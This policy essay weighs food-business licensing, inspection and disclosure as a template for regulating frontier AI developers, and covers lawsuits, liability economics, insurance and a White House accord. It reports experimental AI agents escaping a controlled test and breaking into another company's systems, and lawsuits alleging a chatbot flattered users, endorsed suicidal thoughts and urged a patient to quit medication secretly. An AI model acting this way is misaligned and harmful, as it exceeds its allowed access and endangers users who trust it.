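# Food-Business Rules as a Template for Regulating Frontier AI Developers: Licences, Inspection and Disclosure

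## The comparison with food businesses and the duties it borrows

Campaigners and researchers debating how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the companies that build the most capable AI systems with food businesses. A restaurant in the United States needs a permit, must admit inspectors, and must stop serving at once if an inspector finds a serious enough hazard. Those who make the comparison say an AI company can put a dangerous system on the market before any official has examined it. They usually conclude that AI companies should need licences, admit inspectors and disclose what they know about their products' dangers.

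The comparison is aimed at frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, so the same one may draft a contract, debug software and keep a lonely teenager company. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, adds that such systems can do some things nobody specifically designed them to do. European Union law calls the frontier kind "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. A frontier developer is harder to identify than a restaurant, so legislators usually rely on numerical thresholds, chiefly the amount of computation used in training and the company's revenue. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered models that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations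 in training and cost over $100 million to train. Neither number measures danger directly, and as computing gets cheaper, a model of the same size can fall below the dollar threshold a few years later.

### The sandwich shop and the taco cart

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has told the best-known version of the comparison several times. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, an interview from July 2026, he imagines opening a sandwich shop in New York. The health inspector finds 18 rats in the kitchen and forbids him to sell sandwiches. He replies that he will instead release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists, and superintelligent robots that he does not know how to control. The inspector has to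 admit that all of this is legal. Tegmark had told the story six months earlier at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in a session that Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026) transcribes. In that version the inspector found 53 rats, and Tegmark stressed that the inspection comes before the owner sells the first sandwich.

In *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (Times Union, 2025), Lionel Levine, a Cornell University mathematician who also teaches and researches AI safety, points out that a New York vendor needs a licence, a food safety course and a Department of Health inspection before selling tacos on the sidewalk. By contrast, a company with enough money and talent could train a model able to write malware "without even writing a safety plan". That complaint is now dated, because New York has since passed the RAISE Act. Its sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, present it in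 *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now* as a way to ensure developers have such a plan. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) report in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws* that the state's rules largely matched California's by February 2026.

The comparison predates both stories. Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*, reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a London technology festival in September 2023 that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems". Russell's own proposal has little to do with food regulation, since it forbids certain acts and imposes heavy penalties afterwards. He wanted governments to set red lines, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves or hack into other people's computers. A system that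 crossed one would be removed from the market immediately, and its developer would be fined 10% of annual revenue.

Tegmark also proposed his programme before he began using the food comparison. In his October 2023 statement to US senators, he asked for independent audits and licences before deployment, with the burden of proof on the developer. He did not mention food businesses. His models were the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency responsible for medicines and most foods. By 2025 he was using the food comparison to argue for the programme. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate recorded that year, he complained that the United States had more regulations on sandwiches than on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. People who make nearly the same comparison may therefore be asking for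 quite different laws.

### The argument in premises

Counting rules will not settle whether AI companies face fewer of them than a sandwich shop. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, insists that product liability and other longstanding laws already apply to AI companies; the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI, but not the way the AI industry prefers* quotes her with approval. The interesting difference lies in the timing. A restaurant owner has duties before anyone falls ill, and the argument for giving frontier developers similar duties runs roughly as follows:

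- Buyers and users cannot see whether the product is dangerous.
- Some of the harm falls on people who never agreed to take the risk.
- Competition rewards speed, so a company that takes its time over safety loses ground to one that does not.
- In other trades with these features, the law imposes duties before harm occurs.
- Frontier developers share these features, so the law should impose duties on them before harm occurs too.

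Like a diner who cannot see salmonella, a person who gets a helpful answer from a chatbot cannot tell whether the same model would help someone else build a weapon. But health inspectors know what to look for, while even the chief executives of AI labs, Levine writes, admit they are a long way from understanding how their systems work. If he is right, the hazard may be invisible to the maker and the inspector as well as to the buyer. This seems to strengthen the case for caution but weaken the case for inspection in particular.

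The comparison with food businesses probably understates the case for regulating AI, because an AI developer can harm outsiders whether or not they use its products. A contaminated sandwich mostly harms the person who eats it and anyone they infect. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that experimental agents, AI programs that pursue a task on their own, had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Tegmark counts three further victims.

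The claim about competition rests partly on testimony from inside the industry. Democracy Now! reports that over 1,100 scientists and senior employees of leading AI firms have asked the US government to support international efforts to make it possible to "deliberately pace" development. They would have less reason to ask if they trusted their employers to slow down alone. Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate and a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is less worried, because he suspects that none of the big labs would release a model that looked capable of overthrowing the government. He may be right, but a company that is careful about what it releases can still cause harm during testing, as happened when agents that OpenAI had not released attacked Hugging Face.

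The premise about other trades is accurate today, but the duties that now apply before harm very often exist because of an earlier harm. The Los Angeles Times column lists several examples of law that came late. A court in effect outlawed hydraulic mining in the American West in 1884, after miners had wrecked much of the Sacramento Valley. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, five years after the stock market crash. Doctors had identified black lung in coal miners by the middle of the nineteenth century, but federal oversight of coal dust didn't begin until 1969. Anyone who wants such duties for AI in advance therefore needs a further reason, namely that the first bad accident might be too large to learn from.

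Ball nearly gives that reason himself. He thinks a company should be free to release new technology as long as it does not act with gross negligence or reckless disregard, and that lawsuits should deal with the harm. Tegmark asks whom the company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball concedes the point. He also accepts that if somebody used an OpenAI model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the lawsuits would bankrupt OpenAI and leave most of the loss uncompensated. He agrees that rare but enormous losses are a classic case for using public policy rather than waiting for lawsuits. He would still rather guard against cyberattacks and pathogens downstream of the model than build a large regulatory regime around it.

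The argument from food businesses has a weak version, that frontier developers should carry some duties before harm occurs, and a strong version, that the duties of food businesses would work on them. Ball's concession supports the weak version, at least for catastrophes. His answer to the sandwich comparison disputes the strong one. He says Americans do well when they regulate the restaurant that serves the sandwich, but nobody regulates the restaurant's computers for helping to get the ham and bread delivered. He sees AI models, like those computers, as general-purpose technology whose rules should apply where people use it. Rachel Botsman, an Oxford-affiliated writer on trust who sat on the Davos panel with Tegmark, had a similar instinct. When asked whether people trust AI, she wanted to know what they were trusting it to do.

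This answer works well for a model that a hospital or bank uses, because hospitals and banks already have regulators. It works less well for the July break-in, which involved only the developer and its own experiment, with no downstream business comparable to a restaurant.

At Davos, Tegmark also argued for the strong version by likening different rules for different industries to different rules for people of different skin colour. The analogy fails because legislators deliberately treat trades differently according to their hazards, even within the food trade. The rules could also be made equal by loosening those for food, since Ball thinks that the United States overregulates sandwiches. He has something of a point, at least about food carts. For decades New York City capped the number of permits for them, which limited competition and pavement clutter more than it limited food poisoning.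 Another panellist, Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging service, doubted that rules copied from other industries would address the main problem. In her view, a handful of companies hold the data and the computing power, and everything else follows from that.

### One restaurant, from plans to closure

If Tegmark did open his shop, most of the rules he faced would come from state or local government. The FDA publishes a model Food Code, and states, counties and cities adopt it, alter it or write their own.

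Under the model Code, the owner must submit plans before building or converting the premises, showing the intended menu, the number of meals expected, the layout, the equipment and the surfaces. An official checks them for mistakes that would be expensive to fix later, such as a missing hand sink or a refrigerator too small for the menu. The finished kitchen is then inspected before the owner receives a permit, which covers that owner at that address. New York City's inspection records have a category for restaurants already serving food at the time of the pre-permit inspection, so the line about the first sandwich slightly oversimplifies what happens there.

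From then on, the code governs daily work. Cold food must stay at or below 41°F (5°C) and hot food at or above 135°F (57°C), because bacteria multiply quickly between those temperatures. Chicken must be cooked to 165°F (74°C). Staff with vomiting or diarrhoea must stay away from the food. New York City also requires a supervisor with a food protection certificate, a requirement much like the course in Levine's taco example.

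Inspectors arrive unannounced. The model Code sets six months as the default interval and lets the authority visit risky kitchens more often and simple ones less. The inspector takes temperatures, watches whether people wash their hands, and looks behind the equipment for droppings. In New York City, each violation carries points, with more for severe ones. Up to 13 points earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. A restaurant that misses an A on the first visit gets a second inspection before the grade counts. Restaurants then post their grade cards where passers-by can read them.

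A manager who learns that a food worker has hepatitis A, norovirus or salmonella must tell the health authority. The authority does not depend entirely on the manager's honesty, because doctors and laboratories report many of the same infections, and investigators can trace a cluster of sick people back to a kitchen that reported nothing.

The model Code treats a grossly insanitary condition, such as a rat infestation, as an imminent health hazard, like a sewage backup or the loss of running water. The owner must stop serving without waiting for an order. If he carries on, the authority can suspend his permit immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. He can reopen, often within days, once he has got rid of the rats, blocked the holes and passed another inspection.

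No step in this sequence requires officials to approve individual sandwiches, so the owner can invent one in the morning and sell it at lunch. Officials can allow this because microbiologists worked out long ago which kitchen conditions make people ill. By checking the refrigerator's temperature, an inspector can learn a good deal about the safety of sandwiches that nobody has made yet.

### Meat plants and medicines

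The ham in that sandwich was produced under a much stricter system. In a slaughterhouse under federal inspection, Department of Agriculture staff examine the animals before slaughter and each carcass afterwards, and the plant may not slaughter unless they are present. Plants that only process meat get a visit from an inspector at least once a shift. Meat from either kind of plant needs the government's mark of inspection before it can be sold.

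"As regulated as a sandwich" is a vague standard because two agencies regulate sandwich factories and inspect them at very different intervals. A factory that packs open-faced ham sandwiches comes under the Department of Agriculture, which inspects it daily. If the factory adds a second slice of bread, it comes under the FDA, whose inspections may be years apart.

A new medicine needs premarket approval, which is a licence for a single product. The maker runs trials, usually in animals and then in people, and submits the results to the FDA. The company cannot sell the drug until FDA staff decide that the evidence shows it is safe and effective for a stated use.

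| | Restaurant | Slaughterhouse | New medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the permission covers | One owner at one address | The plant, and then each carcass | One product for stated uses |
| When officials look | Around opening, then at intervals | Throughout slaughter | Before sale |
| What they look at | Premises and working practices | Animals, carcasses and hygiene | The maker's trial results |
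| What stops sales | Suspension of the permit | No mark of inspection | No approval, or its later withdrawal |

Restaurant rules would let a frontier developer release as many models as it liked, with inspectors checking its practices once or twice a year. Slaughterhouse rules would station officials permanently on its premises. Drug rules would stop it from releasing any new model until it had persuaded an agency that the model was safe.

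Speakers often blur the three. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark moves from restaurant kitchen inspections to an "FDA for AI" in a couple of sentences. On Democracy Now! he says that once governments treat AI companies like pharmaceutical companies and restaurants, they will be unable to release new systems before demonstrating that these do not cause harms such as suicides among children. The comparison with pharmaceutical companies supports this, but the one with restaurants does not, because restaurants do not have to show that a new dish is safe before serving it. Cars, which he also lists, do not fit either, because American carmakers certify for themselves that a model meets federal safety standards, and the regulator tests some of the cars afterwards.

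The blurring obscures what a developer would have to prove. Ball objects that most regulators do not ask a company to prove a negative. Aviation officials ask for positive statements about an aeroplane's parts, such as that the metal in a turbine meets a particular technical standard, rather than proof that the aeroplane will never crash. Tegmark replies that the builder of a nuclear reactor has to calculate, before construction, that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, and that AI companies could likewise set out to meet a limit on risk in whatever way they liked. By this point they are arguing about drugs, aircraft and reactors, and no longer about food inspection.

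Tegmark's favourite drug example also supports premarket approval more strongly than his account suggests. He says in the debate that thalidomide, a medicine for morning sickness, caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The usual estimate is nearer 10,000 affected children worldwide. Very few of them were American, mainly because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the company for better evidence and never cleared the drug for sale. Weekly factory inspections would have found nothing wrong, because the pills were made as the manufacturer intended.

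### The Acts of 1906

Federal regulation of food and medicines in the United States took shape in 1906, after a scandal. Reformers had pressed Congress for a food and drug law for years without success. Then Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about immigrant workers in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and the public seized on his descriptions of what went into the meat. President Theodore Roosevelt sent investigators to Chicago, who confirmed much of what Sinclair had written about the filth. On 30 June 1906, Roosevelt signed both the Meat Inspection Act and the Pure Food and Drug Act.

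The Meat Inspection Act put federal inspectors into plants that sold meat across state lines. The largest packers opposed it at first, but supported it once they saw that public distrust was reducing their sales and that a government stamp might win customers back. They also made sure that taxpayers would pay for the inspectors. Smaller packers found the new requirements harder to meet. This history complicates the premise that competition rewards speed, because a visible stamp gave the large packers a commercial reason to want inspection and to shape it in their favour. The inspectors then worked alongside the companies they were supposed to check.

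The weaker Pure Food and Drug Act prohibited adulterated and misbranded food and drugs in interstate trade but did not require manufacturers to show that a product was safe before selling it. Officials had to find the bad product on the market and then win in court. The courts read the Act narrowly. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the Supreme Court held that it covered false statements about a medicine's ingredients but not false claims about what the medicine would cure, so a seller could go on advertising a worthless cancer treatment as long as the label was accurate about the ingredients. In the *Lexington Mill* case of 1914, which concerned bleached flour, the Court required the government to show that an added substance might make the food harmful, not merely that it was present. The Act did not cover cosmetics or medical devices.

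Neither Act set up the inspections that Tegmark's shop would face, which cities and states continued to run. Approval before sale came later, and only for some products. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress required drug makers to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress also required proof of effectiveness and barred the sale of new drugs without the FDA's explicit approval. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called for binding regulation of AI like that of cars, aeroplanes and drugs. As the Los Angeles Times column describes his position, regulation might come too late to work if it is delayed as long as usual.

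## Which laws already bind AI developers, and whether lawsuits are enough

Existing law may already restrict the AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds that the health inspector in Tegmark's story has to admit is legal to release. By late November 2026, at least eleven states had sued OpenAI, mostly under consumer protection law and largely over harm they say ChatGPT does to children. State officials also apply older privacy, anti-discrimination and professional licensing statutes to AI, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026). Private citizens can sue a developer over a defective product or negligence, as they can sue a sandwich shop.

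### Four kinds of law, with a case for each

Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes even if the maker took reasonable care. Food is a product, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot is one. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes twelve lawsuits against OpenAI that a San Francisco court brought together in February 2026. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT fed delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. They blame a "sycophantic" design that pleases and agrees with people who need to be contradicted. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If the judges accept that description, the plaintiffs cannot rely on strict liability and have to prove carelessness instead.

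The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against a maker of companion chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims about the chatbot's design to proceed. National Law Review says the ruling treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the judge left that question open. Both readings are defensible because the judge decided only whether the case could continue, and the parties settled before anyone ruled on the merits. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of the coordinated ChatGPT cases either.

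Negligence law holds the company to a looser standard and gives the plaintiff more to prove, namely that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. After a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, the widow of one victim sued OpenAI. She said ChatGPT had either failed to "connect the dots" in its conversations with the accused man or had never been designed to recognise the threat. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Several plaintiffs have since amended their claims, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss those too, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

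A federal court in California faces a similar question about a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI denies that it shares psychotherapists' duty to alert the authorities to a patient's credible threats, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026). California's Supreme Court created such a duty without legislation in 1976, after a patient murdered a student. Judges could extend it to chatbot companies but have not yet done so.

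State officials can also sue AI developers under consumer protection law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight separate suits that states filed in coordination on 14 October 2026. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming, especially to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. Florida had already sued in June. Texas sued on 23 October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*), and Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2 billion (Freedom Bunker, *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats*, 2026). So far these are accusations, and OpenAI will probably contest most of them for years.

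Rules for particular trades usually bind whoever uses the AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a notice in which the brokerage industry's self-regulator referred its members to their existing duties without creating new ones. Courts have likewise punished lawyers who filed briefs citing cases a chatbot had invented. In a lawsuit filed in October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, are trying to apply a trade's rules to the developer itself. They say that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence, according to *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026).

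According to the family, ChatGPT drew up a schedule that took her from 400 milligrams of her anti-seizure drug to nothing in about 25 days, and urged her not to tell her doctor. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* adds that the lawyers found a contrast in OpenAI's published rules for its models, which forbid reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user wants but let users override the limits on medical advice. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking, said it had since discontinued the model, and had not yet answered in court when the article appeared. If courts accepted the family's licensing theory, general law would come close to banning the sale of medical advice from a chatbot, since no state offers software an ordinary medical licence.

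### What a developer owes before release

So the sandwich claim is wrong as a count of applicable laws. But the sandwich shop is also liable for negligence, defective products and false advertising, and its permit, plan review and inspections are additional requirements. A fair comparison has to look at what the law requires of each business beyond the duties they share.

California and New York have passed statutes that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, although neither makes a company wait for an official's approval. The federal government also has a framework for reviewing frontier models, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the government was withholding it from the public and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public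 Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish it, partly so that Congress could use it in writing a law. Until the framework is published, outsiders cannot tell how much it requires of anyone.

Under negligence law, a developer must take care before release, but hardly anyone can enforce that duty until somebody has suffered harm or is plainly about to. In April 2026 a woman who feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her persuaded a San Francisco judge to act in advance. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that he ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account, which it had already suspended, locked until a further hearing in May. The judge could identify both the person in danger and the person threatening her, which is rarely possible with a model that nobody has used yet.

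Once something has gone wrong, general law can apply to what a developer did before release. Iowa's October suit contains a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and all eight states cite the company's admissions about the July attack on Hugging Face. Such suits partly fill the gap that the attack exposed in Ball's proposal to regulate AI where people use it. But Iowa sued three months after the attack, whereas a food inspector who finds rats can close a kitchen the same afternoon.

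Only a narrower version of the slogan is true. A restaurant owner must get an official's approval before opening, but no published American law requires a frontier developer to get approval before releasing a model.

### The case for relying on general law

Many lawyers think this is right. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives perhaps the fullest defence of doing less. He argues that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it, as they did with the printing press and comic books. Legislators acting on that fear have to guess how the technology will develop, and the procedures for changing a rule are so slow that a wrong guess may outlast the technology. The largest companies also have the strongest incentive to shape the rules and the most money to comply with them. His example is a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify their users'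 ages. Bluesky, a small competitor of the largest platforms, left the state, and Mastodon, which is smaller still, said it lacked the means to comply.

Courts, by contrast, hear evidence about an injury that has already happened and apply principles that hold for every trade. Dickinson would accept some new law, but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general". The Cato Institute likewise prefers laws that target a harm, such as fraud, regardless of the technology used. It accepts that old rules may sometimes fit AI badly, and suggests that regulators suspend them for limited trials.

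The ChatGPT cases lend this argument some support. A legislature writing an AI licensing law in 2021 would probably have worried about biased hiring software or deepfakes. It is very unlikely to have required tests for excessive flattery, which is now among the main complaints in the lawsuits. Grieving families and their lawyers found that hazard by reading chat logs.

General law can also hurt a very large company. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million against Meta over harm to children, and that a judge then added more than $500 million and ordered the company to overhaul its products for young users. In June 2026 a California judge refused to overturn a separate verdict against Meta and YouTube. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*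 explains that the judge distinguished the content on a platform from the design of the platform itself, a distinction AI plaintiffs will want to use. Meta is appealing. But Instagram launched in 2010, and children who joined then were adults long before any of these verdicts.

Waiting for proof of a gap in the law is therefore most reasonable where the harm that reveals it would be tolerable, as it usually would be with bad tax advice. If the gap concerns engineered pandemics, the evidence that would satisfy Dickinson might arrive too late to help prevent one.

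His position also depends on general law staying in place. Proposals for federal preemption, which would displace state AI laws, often exempt "generally applicable" ones, but Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, finds little agreement on what the phrase means. California's frontier statute would probably not qualify, because it singles out AI companies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify because it forbids copying a musician's voice by any technical means, but legislators clearly passed it because of AI. If Congress preempted state AI laws while relying on existing law to cover AI, it could unintentionally remove part of that existing law.

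Lina Khan, the former trade commissioner, accepts half of Dickinson's argument. In an October 2026 article, she argues that existing laws already apply to AI companies. She notes that several judges have let lawsuits against them go forward, and that executives can be personally liable. She wants state and federal enforcers to use these laws immediately to pursue executives over the Hugging Face attack. But she also thinks Congress must legislate, and suggests mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. She argues mostly from history, noting that Congress took similar steps for banks, drugs and nuclear materials, and that companies that promise to regulate themselves tend to disappoint. She spends less time on why lawsuits would fall short, which economists have studied in some detail.

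### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

A company that cares only about money will spend on safety up to the amount it expects to save in damages. That gives the right level of care if it expects to pay for all the harm it does. Let *p* be the probability of an accident, *D* the damage, *W* the most the company can pay, and *q* the chance that the victims can prove their case. The company's expected payment is then

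*p* × *q* × (the smaller of *D* and *W*),

while society's expected loss is *p* × *D*.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its victims would certainly win in court. Society's expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The company's expected loss is only 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, because it can lose no more than it is worth. A $3 billion precaution that removed the risk would leave society $7 billion better off but the company $2 billion worse off, so the company would decline it. If the possible damage doubled to $2 trillion, the company's expected loss would still be $1 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court's judgment cannot cost it more than it has.

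Even a frontier developer worth trillions of dollars could be unable to pay for a catastrophe it caused. An opinion article in Common Dreams, citing press reports, says that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. But a company's market value is mostly a forecast of its future profits, and much of it would vanish soon after a trillion-dollar accident. Victims might also have to compete with other creditors, since Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, most of it non-cancellable. Even $2 trillion in cash would cover only 2% of the loss from the $100 trillion pandemic that Ball and Tegmark discussed.

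Even a company that could afford all the damage it causes may pay for only part of it, because some victims can't prove what caused their injuries. If only one victim in five could prove it, the company would expect to pay a fifth of the damage. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, are suing OpenAI, which argues that his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In another case, a man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let the two estates sue in separate courts, reasoning that whether the chatbot caused the murder is not quite the same question as whether it caused the suicide.

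These cases are comparatively easy because the company holds a transcript. It would be much harder to show which model, if any, had given a terrorist the decisive step in making a pathogen, particularly if he had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on his own machine.

The Common Dreams article puts most weight on harm that money cannot repair. It argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay afterwards, which would be false after a catastrophe on the scale that AI companies themselves describe. But courts regularly award damages for deaths, which money cannot undo either, and the prospect of paying still makes companies more careful. Deterrence fails completely only if the disaster leaves no working court, or no company with anything to lose.

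### Insurance and its limits

Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the company's expected loss and society's. If Congress made the $100 billion company insure itself against the full $1 trillion loss, a fair premium would be about $10 billion, before the insurer's costs and profit. An insurer that could verify the $3 billion precaution would cut the premium by more than the precaution's cost, so the company would want to take it.

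*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers make their customers safer. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay. Insurers can counter this by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging riskier customers more, monitoring them, and refusing cover to those who ignore safety standards. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard. Trout expects the most from insurance against catastrophes that harm outsiders, because market pressure is weakest there. The victims of a cyberattack, for example, can't put pressure on a developer by switching to a competitor, as a customer who dislikes a chatbot's advice can.

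Trout doubts that such a market would arise by itself and proposes a narrow legal mandate covering catastrophes rather than routine claims. The mandate would encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. It would also bar developers from relying solely on captives, insurers owned by the companies they insure, because these leave the risk with the developer.

Mandatory insurance seems the most promising alternative to a public inspector, but it has several problems. A trillion dollars is probably more than the combined capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. If the mandate required only $100 billion of cover, the fair premium would drop to $1 billion and the company would again refuse the precaution. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957 and capped what reactor operators would owe. Insurers would also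 struggle to set premiums, because they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other fields have charged too little to win customers, and have encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. A mutual insurer owned by a few developers would give each of them a reason to worry about the others' safety, but it would also give them a shared interest in low premiums.

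To do the job well, an insurer, like a government inspector, would need access to the company and some way to measure how dangerous its models are.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies chose a lighter arrangement. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its main clauses, which describe four layers of control:

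- Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
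- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and see that repairs happen.

The companies also promised to meet and agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they have no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Under the same arrangement, a food business would hire its own inspector and agree on maximum refrigerator temperatures with its competitors.

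The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, so a signatory that dismissed its auditor would face no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, but sets no date for doing so. Khan expects little from such promises. She recalls that Meta began its own self-governance programme around 2018, and that juries later learned it had been concealing evidence of harm to children.

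Older law might give the accord slightly more force than its text does. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of, among other things, failing to fulfil a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they treat as part of a false show of safety. A signatory that advertised its external audits but didn't carry them out could face the same accusation. But the state would be suing over a misleading statement, and a company that openly withdrew from the accord would not be making one.

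## Licences: permission to operate and the power to suspend it

A restaurant has to close if it loses its licence, whereas an AI company can leave the White House accord and keep operating. Officials can withhold a licence until the applicant satisfies them, and they can suspend it later in an emergency. Tegmark's rat story is mostly about suspension, while most proposals to license AI companies are about withholding.

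### What a developer would need permission for

A licence can cover the operator, the premises or the product. A restaurant permit covers the owner and the address, but not each dish. Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the FDA, too, mostly inspects food without approving it before sale, so people who ask for an "FDA for AI" are nearly always thinking of how the agency regulates medicines. One large exception in food law is new additives, which need FDA approval unless experts generally recognise them as safe. For decades, companies could decide for themselves that an additive met this exemption, without telling the agency. An approval rule for AI could develop the same loophole if developers decided which of their models were new enough to need review.

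An operator's licence for a frontier developer would depend on whether the company has competent safety staff, a testing plan and someone with the authority to halt a project. Once licensed, it could release as many models as it liked. A premises licence would cover the data centre, and the main question would probably be whether a thief could copy the model files stored there. For a product licence, the company would submit test results for one model and wait for a decision.

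Most proposals include the product licence, and some add an operator's licence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for both in 2023. In testimony quoted in AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), he proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", along with specific tests that a model would have to pass before deployment. The same study quotes a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who suggested a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and potentially another to develop one.

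When a licence is required matters as much as what it covers. Before training, officials have no model to test, but they can examine the company's security and its forecasts of what the model will be able to do. That evidence is weak, but this is their only chance to act before a dangerous model exists. Before release, they can test the finished model, as they would a drug, though the company's own staff may have been using it for months by then.

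A licence for internal use would fill that gap, and it would have applied to the experimental agents that broke into Hugging Face. But testing a model is a kind of internal use, so a ban on unlicensed use would also prevent the tests. Drug law avoids this problem by letting a company that wants to give an experimental drug to people file its plans with the FDA and start after 30 days unless the agency objects. A frontier developer could likewise get permission for contained trials first and wider internal use later.

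### The case for approval before release

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, studied the FDA to see what an AI regulator could learn from it. It concluded that approval before sale is potentially the strongest point to intervene, because that is when the company most wants something from the regulator. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA can still demand a recall or a new warning, but it has much less influence. Fines are weaker still against rich technology companies, which can treat them as a business expense.

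In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain that a drug company tests more than it otherwise would because the FDA is harder to satisfy than the company's own managers. They add that the company has reason to behave well even after one drug is approved, since most of its future profit will come from drugs the agency has yet to consider. These incentives should carry over to AI rather well, because a frontier developer also depends on its next product for income and would hesitate to mislead an agency that had to approve it.

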